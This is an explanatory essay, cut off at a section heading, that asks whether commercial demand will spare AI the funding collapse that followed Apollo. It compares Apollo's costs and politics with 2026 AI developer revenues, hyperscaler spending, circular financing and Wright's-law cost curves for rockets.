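# Whether commercial demand will spare AI the stagnation that followed Apollo

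## What was the Apollo pattern, and why might AI differ?

NASA, the US civilian space agency, ran the Apollo program from 1960 to 1973 and landed people on the Moon six times, first in July 1969 and last in December 1972. For the next half-century, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometers up where space stations circle. In the Apollo pattern, a project reaches a celebrated goal, its funding falls, and the capability then stops improving or disappears.

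The comparison with AI has become more pointed since September 2026, when OpenAI's president said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. If that was AI's equivalent of the Moon landing, funding might soon fall. The usual reply is that a government paid for Apollo, but companies and investors pay for most of AI because they expect customers. People who rely on a product every working day have no reason to stop paying for it because it has passed a milestone. This argument is plausible, but it depends on a particular reading of what happened to Apollo.

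### From Kennedy's goal to the last landing

In May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to back a Moon landing before the end of the decade. The United States then had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, a commentary on one of Kennedy's taped conversations. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) quotes his warning to Congress of "very heavy costs" over many years. Congress agreed, and Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years, to a peak of roughly $42 billion a year in inflation-adjusted dollars. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019) puts the total workforce, including contractors,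 at some 400,000 people.

Two totals circulate for the cost of Apollo, about $20 billion and about $25 billion in the dollars of the time. The lower one counts spacecraft, rockets and operations but leaves out the launch sites, the tracking network and the salaries of civil servants, according to *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019). Casey Dreier, who heads space policy at the Planetary Society, a nonprofit that promotes space exploration, calculated a total that includes them. He used the budgets NASA sent to Congress each year, which list what the agency had contracted to spend two years earlier, and got $25.8 billion, within 1.6% of the sum NASA reported to Congress in 1973. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* converts Dreier's total to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, or $338 billion with the robotic probes and Gemini flights that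 prepared the way.

Apollo's burden looks smaller when measured against the economy. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, an analysis for Congress, Stine (2009) puts Apollo at 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product in its peak year. Those shares are probably a little low, because her cost figures come from a table that omits all indirect costs and that Dreier tells readers not to use. NASA as a whole took about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966.

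That peak came three years before the first landing. Much of the decline from 1966 was normal for a large engineering project, since designing and testing a rocket costs more than flying one that works. The abandonment came later. NASA had planned missions through Apollo 20, but in 1970 it cancelled three of the remaining landings. In its budget proposal in 1973, quoted by the Planetary Society, NASA stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no Apollo funding for the following year. The last Saturn V, the rocket that had carried crews to the Moon, launched the Skylab space station in 1973. The last Apollo spacecraft flew in 1975, to meet a Soviet crew in orbit.

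### What the government was buying

Popular demand did not sustain Apollo. Roger Launius, a historian at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, collected the surveys of the period in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003). He reports that most Americans thought throughout the 1960s that the program was not worth its cost. The one exception is a poll from July 1969, the month of the first landing, when only 53% said it was. Between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. Launius cautions that answers about funding depend heavily on how the question is worded, and the same public thought well of NASA in general but would have preferred to spend the money on something else. When the pollster Harris asked people in April 1970 to look back on the landing, a majority were again opposed, according to The New Atlantis.

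Kennedy explained his reasons for Apollo in a recorded meeting with NASA's administrator, James Webb, and other officials on 21 November 1962. They were discussing whether the program needed another $400 million or so to stay on schedule, and Kennedy asked Webb whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority. Webb said it was one of several, and that he wanted a broad lead in space, including the science. Kennedy replied that weather satellites and research could wait, but the landing was "in a sense a race", and the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system". Otherwise, he said, the country should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space". These quotations come from the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, which Dwayne Day prepared from the recording. NASA's commentary calls Apollo a political decision to achieve a political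 goal. It also notes that Kennedy twice proposed a joint Moon mission to the Soviets, which suggests that he did not want the Moon for its own sake.

A less famous exchange from the same meeting bears more directly on AI. Webb warned that if he declared the landing the overriding priority, he would lose the support of able people in industry and the universities, who wanted a lasting base to build on. Kennedy answered that those people were not going to pay for it. The people who wanted continuing use of space therefore did not control the funding. Kennedy seems to have seen this weakness himself. In a conversation with Webb the following year, he worried that without some military use to justify the spending, the program would "look like a stunt" (JFK Library, 2011).

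There are several explanations for why crewed exploration then stopped. The race was over, the Vietnam War and poverty at home competed for the money, and voters had never liked the cost. Some scholars also describe Apollo as a social bubble, a burst of shared enthusiasm that was bound to pass. These explanations can all be true, but Apollo also had a single payer, the US government, that could end the program and did, which is what matters for the comparison with AI.

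After 1972, nobody left low Earth orbit until Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's return-to-the-Moon program, took off with four astronauts on 1 April 2026. They flew around the far side of the Moon on 6 April (NASA, 2026), passing about 4,000 miles from the surface without landing, and came down in the Pacific on 10 April. They reached 252,756 miles from Earth, farther than anyone before them, according to The Indian Express' *Artemis II astronauts complete milestone voyage around the moon*. Under NASA's plans as of April, the next mission would stay near Earth in 2027 and practise docking with commercial landers, and a later one would attempt a landing in 2028 at the earliest (Cutmore, 2026, *Artemis II in pictures*). If that date holds, more than 55 years will have passed between crewed Moon landings. NASA could not reuse Apollo's machinery. It needed a new rocket, a new capsule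 and new landers, on a budget that Dreier puts at about $6 billion a year on average since 2017, a seventh of Apollo's peak.

### Plateau, retreat and the product that AI companies sell

Apollo combined two outcomes that can occur separately, a plateau and a retreat. The frontier is the best performance any system has reached at a given time. In a plateau, the frontier stops rising but people keep using what exists. A retreat is worse, because someone withdraws a capability that once worked or nobody can reproduce it any longer. The Moon landings ended in retreat, but a technology can also plateau for decades and remain a good business.

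Commercial demand here means what buyers pay to use a product, not what investors put into the company that makes it. News reports about "money pouring into AI" often mix the two. A demonstration proves that something can be done at least once, whatever it costs. Apollo achieved that but never reached wide deployment, meaning routine use by many buyers at a price they pay repeatedly.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a much vaguer goal than Kennedy's. Anyone with a television could see whether a man was standing on the Moon, but two informed people can disagree about whether the same AI system qualifies as AGI. The vagueness may help AI's funding, since nobody can easily declare that the goal has been met.

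AI here mostly means language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the parameters when it predicts poorly, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The developer pays for all this computation, called training compute, before the first sale. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Every answer uses chip time and electricity, so the cost of inference grows with use. Developers sell monthly subscriptions, and they charge companies that build the model into their own software by the amount of text that goes in and out. A customer's payment therefore has to cover inference before any of it can help pay to train a successor.

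### The argument that success will feed AI

Spelled out, the case for thinking that AI will escape the Apollo pattern goes like this:

1. Apollo had one buyer, the US government, which was also the main user of what it bought.
2. That buyer wanted an event. Once Americans had landed first, another landing added little to what it had paid for.
3. AI has many buyers, and they pay for continuing use.
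4. A better model is useful for more things, so buyers pay more in total.
5. Developers spend that income, and what investors advance on the strength of it, on the next model.
6. Success therefore raises AI's funding, where it ended Apollo's.

The tape and Stine's analysis both support the half about Apollo. One of Stine's tests for whether Apollo is a useful model for other research programs is who the customer is, and she classes Apollo's technology as mainly for government use. The half about AI is more doubtful.

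Many people and firms pay for AI, but they may cover only a small part of its cost. Investors who fund developers are buying a share of future profits, and may change their minds long before customers do. If customers do cover only a small part, AI depends for now on fairly few backers who could lose patience at the same time, which is closer to Apollo's position than the argument from commercial demand implies. Some of those backers may also be paying to reach AGI first, a one-time goal much like Kennedy's Moon landing.

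Better models may not bring developers more income. A firm that uses AI to sort its mail may find this year's model good enough and spend next year's savings on something else, or competition between developers may push prices down so far that buyers keep most of the benefit. More income may not speed up progress either. The Lunar Module, the craft that took astronauts down to the surface, was the part of Apollo that determined the landing date. According to NASA's commentary, more funding would not have delivered it sooner, because money could not help its designers solve their technical problems faster. The argument also depends on no government forbidding the spending and no accident stopping it.

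Stine's other example suggests that aiming at a market is not enough by itself. After the oil crises of the 1970s, the US government spent heavily on energy research in the hope of developing commercially viable fuels. By 1986 oil prices had fallen markedly, and the funding had dropped with them. Funding therefore rose and fell steeply, as it had for Apollo. But this was public money spent in anticipation of customers, so the example casts more doubt on whether expected demand can sustain funding than on whether actual demand can.

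Even if every premise holds, commercial demand protects AI better against retreat than against a plateau. Customers who pay for continuing use give a company a reason to keep the service running, but they give it a reason to advance the technology only if they will pay extra for improvements or might leave for a rival.

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, made an early case for the other side in a June 2025 blog post, *Will The Money People Pull The Plug On The A.I. “Space Race”?* (Gorman 2025). He compared the largest models to the Moon landings in scale and cost, and AGI to the Moon cities that people in his childhood thought were a few years away. He wrote that somebody eventually looked at the balance sheet for space and decided it was not worth it, and that AI's backers, who were growing impatient, would do the same, perhaps quite soon. He saw AI as a massively subsidized product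 with no use that came close to justifying its cost.

The post is short and gives no figures, and Gorman says he is guessing about how long the backers will wait. Its technical argument is dated. He thought models were becoming less reliable, and his example of the frontier was o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones far surpass. His financial argument, however, directly challenges the premise that customers are the ones paying, and a more capable model does not refute it if each new one also costs more than it brings in.

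Gorman also questions the assurance that existing models would survive even if training stopped. He points out that somebody would have to host them and that their knowledge would stay frozen, leaving a programmer stuck with an old version of Python forever. He is right that a plateau would feel like decline to users, since the software and the world around the model would keep changing. Hosting is the lesser problem. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy, which nobody could do with a Saturn V, and keeping it in service takes only enough paying users to cover inference, much less than training a replacement would take.

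## Who pays for AI, and how much comes from customers?

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs and less than half of OpenAI's. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models, which it sells mainly to businesses. The two companies' accounts are the best available evidence of whether users could pay for AI without other funding.

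Besides customers, the money for AI comes from investors who buy shares in the developers, lenders who finance data centers, and the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all spend profits from shopping, software or advertising on AI. Adding up the whole industry's spending counts some of the same money two or three times. For example, when a law firm pays Anthropic a dollar, Anthropic may pass on more than half of it to Google for computing, and Google may use that to pay a chip supplier.

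### What customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had to disclose its finances in a prospectus, the S-1, before selling shares to the public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus of 2 November, reports revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for July to September, which puts operating costs at about $17.5 billion.

Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $9.863 billion, or 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) also reports about $10 billion. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business site relaying an article in The Verge, gave $17.5 billion for computing alone, which would account for the whole loss even before salaries. Somebody probably mistook total operating costs for the cost of computing.

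Unusual expenses contributed to Anthropic's small operating loss. The company had bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost more than long ones, and it said they caused most of the fall in its margin. It also recorded about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion, compared with $974 million the quarter before.

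OpenAI is private, so its figures come from documents that it showed investors on 10 November and that The Wall Street Journal saw. According to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, revenue grew by roughly half in a quarter while the operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of employees' pay in shares, whereas Anthropic's loss includes such pay, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026). The table compares the two companies with and without pay in shares.

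| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating costs, including pay in shares | $17.5 billion | about $23.5 billion |
| Part of those costs that revenue covered | 97% | 43% |
| Operating costs without pay in shares (or Anthropic's donation charges) | $14.4 billion | about $20.9 billion |
| Part of those costs that revenue covered | 118% | 48% |

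Customers covered about two-thirds of the two companies' combined costs, including pay in shares. The gap between the companies is probably a little smaller than it looks, because they record sales through cloud partners differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Anthropic counts such sales in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Anthropic's method adds the partner's cut to both revenue and costs, which pushes the ratio of revenue to costs toward 100%. If OpenAI added $2 billion to both in the same way, its customers would appear to cover 47% of its costs instead of 43%.

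Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. Nearly all of the difference, $21.9 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the right to receive them, and the company had to record the increase in what it owed as a loss. The revaluation used no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

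OpenAI's quarter is harder to reconcile with reports in September that its run rate was nearly $70 billion. A run rate is recent revenue multiplied up to a full year, so $10 billion a quarter is a run rate of $40 billion. Because revenue was growing fast, September would have been above the quarter's monthly average, but it could hardly have been that far above. A $70 billion run rate would require about $5.8 billion of revenue in September alone, leaving $2.1 billion each for July and August, slightly less than OpenAI averaged per month in the spring. Steady growth of 50% a quarter would have put September's run rate at around $45 billion.

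In October, OpenAI gave a run rate of about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026). The September reports may have presented a year-end forecast as a current figure. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that its run rate had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

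### What investors added

On 18 November, Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that it was selling about 956 million shares and existing shareholders another 24 million. Anthropic's shares come to $79.4 billion. Seven of its suppliers and partners had agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price, which brings the company's total to about $105 billion before fees. Reports of more than $107 billion, such as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), include the roughly $2 billion that went to existing shareholders.

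Anthropic's stock market debut was the largest on record, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. The sale brought the company more than three times what customers had paid it in the first nine months of the year.

Customers nearly cover Anthropic's current costs, and investors are funding its growth into a much larger company. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing. About half falls due before 2031, and $69.8 billion within 12 months of September 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that Anthropic needs its annual revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to afford this. Goldman Sachs analysts do not expect the company to have cash left over after investment in any year before 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster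 debut* (2026).

OpenAI needs investors just to cover its present costs, and they have become harder to persuade. In March it completed a $122 billion funding round, the largest private one in Silicon Valley's history. In the autumn it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, met little interest, and lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, CzechCrunch reports. By mid-November it had raised $11 billion, about as much as it lost in the third quarter alone. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) describes that $11 billion as the first part of the round. OpenAI has postponed its stock market debut until 2027.

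AI's backers did not all lose patience at once. In the same few weeks, in a falling market, they gave OpenAI less than it wanted and Anthropic more than it had first planned to raise. But Anthropic's valuation also fell with the market. In early October, prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion. After the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, they discussed valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, though Anthropic's customers had not suddenly stopped paying.

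### The hyperscalers' profits and debts

The largest sums come from companies that already had other businesses. Murugaboopathy (2026) analyzed the accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle for Reuters in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations generated a record $542.9 billion in cash, but they spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure (capex), mostly for data centers, chips and power. Capex had not previously exceeded operating cash in any comparable period since the data began in 2011. A year earlier, the five companies had $143.5 billion left after capex.

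The research organization Epoch AI had predicted this. It calculated that capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, so capex would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported. The companies have since cut back on buying their own shares, the easiest outlay to stop. Alphabet and Meta bought none in the first nine months of 2026, after spending $66.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

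Most of this operating cash comes from customers buying other things, such as advertising, software or household goods. As long as those older businesses thrive, the spending can continue even if AI sales have a bad year. But AI can also weaken the businesses that pay for it. Growth in Google's search advertising slowed from 17% to 12% in the third quarter, and Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, acknowledged that searches in the company's AI Mode earn less.

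Borrowing fills much of the remaining gap. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capex, generated $42.4 billion from operations and raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt. Alphabet borrowed $29 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Microsoft, which had financed its buildout without borrowing, issued $25 billion of bonds. Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to borrow over $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $121 billion, but counts only bonds.

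Some obligations never appear in such totals. In one common arrangement, a separate company borrows to build a data center and the hyperscaler signs a long lease for it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by the world's central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing". The credit rating agency Moody's estimated that five hyperscalers had committed $662 billion to data center leases that had not yet started, according to Fortune. Debts and leases make the funding more rigid, because a company can skip a share buyback in a bad year but still owes rent and interest.

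### How AI's spending compares with Apollo's

AI spending is already far larger than Apollo's in dollars. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion on capex in the third quarter and may spend $740 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The 2026 total would be about 2.4 times the cost of the whole Apollo program ($309 billion in 2025 dollars) and nearly 18 times Apollo's funding in its peak year. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* uses a broader definition of AI spending and cites a forecast of $2.5 trillion for 2026.

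These comparisons adjust for inflation but not for the growth of the economy since the 1960s. Apollo took about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts investment in AI infrastructure at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice Apollo's share. *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management (no relation to the Moon program), puts the hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure at about 2% of GDP.

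The two estimates differ because they measure different things. Juniewicz counts only investment inside the United States. To separate AI from ordinary computing, she extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer spending and attributes only the growth above it to AI. Hyperscaler capex includes data centers abroad and Amazon's warehouses. Neither figure includes AI researchers' salaries.

A share of GDP also doesn't show how heavy the burden is for whoever is paying. Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in its peak year, and Washington could have continued it indefinitely. The five hyperscalers spent 103% of their operating cash on capex in the first nine months of 2026. By that measure, AI's payers are much nearer their limit than Apollo's ever was. But unlike a Saturn V, which flew once, a data center can earn rent for years.

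### When suppliers fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose Google buys $10 billion of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the money on Google's cloud service. Google records $10 billion in sales and Anthropic gets computing capacity, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If Anthropic later sells what it produced with that capacity, the arrangement was an ordinary investment. Otherwise, Google loses a customer and its Anthropic shares lose their value at the same time.

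AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026). These suppliers of chips, memory or cloud capacity provided about a quarter of the money Anthropic raised. Amazon already owned nearly 15% of the company and Google around 13%.

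Suppliers can also help by guaranteeing loans, which requires no money up front. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic, or the data center company Fluidstack, stops paying for certain installations. Lenders know Google's finances much better than Anthropic's, so the guarantee makes the loans cheaper and attracts more lenders. The supplier sells more chips but takes on a liability that comes due only when its customer is in trouble. Anthropic's prospectus warns that some of its computing providers depend on outside financing, and that if this financing became unavailable, capacity it had contracted for "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

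These ties make a downturn more likely to spread, but most of Anthropic's money comes from elsewhere. The suppliers' $26 billion would cover a little over a third of the computing and other commitments due within a year, and about 3% of the full $895 billion. Anthropic will have to get nearly all of the rest from customers and other investors.

### Zitron's case that demand is overstated

Ed Zitron, a technology critic who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, thinks that circular money accounts for much of the apparent demand for AI. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, Zitron (2026) argues that most of the recent growth in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses comes from two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which "cannot exist without being funneled tens of billions of dollars each year". He adds that some of that money comes from the cloud companies themselves, including $10 billion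 from Google to Anthropic, with up to $30 billion more to follow, and a total of $50 billion from Amazon to OpenAI. He also complains that none of the three reports its AI revenue separately. Microsoft disclosed an AI run rate of $37 billion in one quarter and gave no figure in the next.

Bank analysts' estimates support him on how concentrated the business is. Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up* cites a UBS estimate that AI brings in 26% of the 2026 revenue of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and a Barclays estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least 73% of that AI revenue. Together, these imply that the two developers provide about 19% of AWS's revenue, though combining different banks' estimates makes this rough. Based on similar figures, OpenAI's share at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, is about 18%. Future orders are more concentrated. Half of the cloud companies' backlog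 of undelivered orders, worth $748 billion, depends on the same two developers, according to figures from The Information in Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Circular Psychosis*.

However, demand for cloud computing is not the same as demand for AI products. Even if the cloud companies depend on two customers, those two may have millions of their own, and Anthropic's prospectus, published almost three months after Zitron's essay, shows that Anthropic does. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in the preceding 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). About 250 had brought in at least $10 million. Customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. Usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months, so most of the money paid for work the models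 did, not for subscriptions that customers might have forgotten to cancel.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among Anthropic's customers, which could make its revenue partly circular too. As a rough check, the prospectus shows that customers outside the five largest generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, or $13.4 billion. Even if all the revenue from the top five was suppliers' money coming back, the rest would have covered 76% of Anthropic's operating costs. Some of the smaller customers may be start-ups spending their own investors' money, but the prospectus does not show how many. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and it may lose that income as it enforces those rules.

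Zitron's description fits OpenAI better. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, but they are only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is much less than its losses. On average, more than half of the money OpenAI pays cloud companies comes from investors. Zitron is therefore right that cloud revenue overstates what final users pay, but he goes too far in treating both developers as if neither had an adequate business of its own.

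Demand for AI exists, but its continued growth is less certain. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is nearing saturation. Growth did not appear to slow further in October, when Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, a pace of nearly 50% a quarter. Anthropic also estimates that price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so usage must have grown faster than revenue.

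### Demand or a race?

Kennedy said privately that he was paying for a race, whereas hyperscaler executives usually say they are responding to demand. When an analyst asked in October 2025 whether AI was a bubble, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that the company still could not meet customers' needs: "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not" (Day, 2025, *AI spending spree tests investors' patience at Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet*). Her statement fits Azure's growth, though some of the demand she described came from OpenAI, which was spending investors' money.

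Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has been more open about building ahead of demand. In the same week as Hood's remark, he told investors that Meta would have options if it built too much. A year later he said that Muse, Meta's AI agent program, could become profitable only if Meta reduced the cost of computing. He expected efficiency to improve tenfold within the next year, though this would take considerable investment. Meta is using advertising revenue to bet on future customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that the company's capex in 2027 will be well above this year's $220 billion.

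None of these statements amounts to Kennedy's claim that being first is the point. The companies do seem to be competing for position, but in a more ordinary commercial way. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win business from Anthropic in a quarter when it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. It hopes to keep the customers it gains, so winning the competition would still leave it a reason to continue, whereas the first Moon landing removed the government's reason. Still, part of the current spending depends on the rivalry. If OpenAI or one of the hyperscalers dropped out, the others could keep their customers with smaller price cuts and less new capacity.

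## How do paying customers keep a technology advancing?

OpenAI's price cuts would make sense in the long run if winning more customers also made each answer cheaper to produce. Many industries have grown this way. A company sells a product and spends part of the income on making more of it. With practice, its staff waste less material and find faster methods, and the company can afford machinery that a few orders could not pay for. Its costs fall, so it can sell to people who could not justify the old price. The larger market then makes research more worthwhile, because a change that saves a dollar per unit saves a thousand dollars on a thousand units and a million dollars on a million.

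The process can stop if a company without rivals keeps the savings as profit. It can also stop if customers prefer a cheaper product to a better one, as air travellers did when they chose low fares over speed.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, observed that the cost of building an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. His rule, now known as Wright's law, is

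C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) the cost of the nth, and b a number that sets how fast costs fall. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, b is about 0.32. The usual explanation, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets it out, is that total output measures experience, and experience leads to improvements. Ford's Model T followed the law quite well.

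NASA launched 13 Saturn Vs. Going from one to 13 takes about 3.7 doublings, so if each doubling cut the unit cost by 20%, the last rocket would have cost about 44% as much as the first. To save another 20%, NASA would have needed 13 more rockets, and for the next 20% another 26. A product whose cumulative output rises a thousandfold goes through about ten doublings, which at the same rate would cut its unit cost to about 11% of the original. The 20% is only an illustration, but at any rate of learning, a program that builds a few enormous machines has few doublings in which to reduce costs.

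Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted several rules to the data up to a past date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much is produced, was a close second.

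The two rules perform similarly because output in most of these industries grew exponentially. If output doubles every five years, "20% per doubling" and "20% every five years" are the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules also tend to be wrong in the same cases, even though the forecasts from Wright's law used the industry's actual future production.

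The comparison with Apollo depends heavily on which rule is right. Under Moore's law, a technology would keep getting cheaper after its customers left. The data on the 62 technologies are not enough to tell which rule holds, because annual output rarely fell by much. Lower prices may also have caused the higher output rather than resulted from it, since people buy more of something once it is cheap. A better test would be an industry that lost its main customer and later found others.

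### Rockets with and without customers

Spaceflight comes close to that test. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) estimates the cost of more than 4,400 launches since 1960, excluding rocket design costs. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. After the Saturn V retired, the cost rose slightly and then barely moved until the early 1990s. By 2025 it had fallen to $3,868.

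Rockets kept flying through the two decades when costs stayed flat, so production alone did not make them cheaper. Most buyers were governments, which wanted reliable rockets built at home and would pay extra for them. From the 1980s, private companies began to launch their own satellites, mainly for telecommunications, and they cared more about cost. During the Cold War, the cost per kilogram fell by 17% with each doubling of the total payload launched, and afterwards it fell by about 44% per doubling.

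Terzi and Nicoli read this as preliminary evidence that rivalry between states improved efficiency less than private business and international cooperation later did. But other things also changed. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh points out in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* (2019) that better computers let companies build rockets that steer themselves back to Earth and made much smaller satellites useful.

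The average cost of a launch has fallen since 1995 mainly because customers moved their cargo to cheaper rockets. Practice in building the same rocket explains little of the fall. Within a family of related rockets, costs dropped by only about 6% each time the number built doubled. At that rate, the thirteenth Saturn V would have cost 80% as much as the first. Apollo's designers had no cheaper rocket to move to, and nobody had much reason to develop one because the only customer was about to leave.

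In 2025 SpaceX launched its partly reusable Falcon 9 more than 165 times, so in an average month it flew about as many times as the Saturn V ever did. Many of those flights carried satellites for Starlink, the internet service that SpaceX sells. The payload that the world's rockets carry each year has grown by 31% a year since 2020, compared with 4% a year over the previous two decades.

The US government helped start this business. Falcon 9 arrived in 2010 with support from COTS, a NASA program to develop private cargo flights to the International Space Station, and Terzi and Nicoli find that costs began to fall faster from that year. Around the same time, Haigh writes, the government moved away from paying companies up front to build equipment to its specifications, and toward buying rides on rockets they had developed themselves. Armed forces also depend on satellites for communication,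 navigation and observation. The state is therefore still a customer of launch companies, but it now buys a service it will need again next year, and others buy it too.

Crewed flights to the Moon found no paying customers. A $30 million prize for the first private landing, even by a robot, expired unclaimed after 11 years. NASA therefore had to pay for a new generation of Moon rockets itself, while commercial launches were getting cheaper.

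Launch is still a small market compared with the ones that have made other technologies cheap. The price of solar panels fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, less than the cost of launch did over the same period, but manufacturers sold far more of them. The price per watt therefore dropped by 99.8% between 1975 and 2023, from $130 to 31 cents, while the cost of launch fell by 85%. SpaceX's share of the market, about three-quarters of the world's payload, may also matter. A company that dominant can keep its savings instead of lowering prices, and Terzi and Nicoli cite some evidence that this is already happening. They expected SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, to enter service in late 2026 at a cost to SpaceX of about $1,000 per kilogram, but customers could pay a good deal more.

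### What Apollo's orders did for microchips

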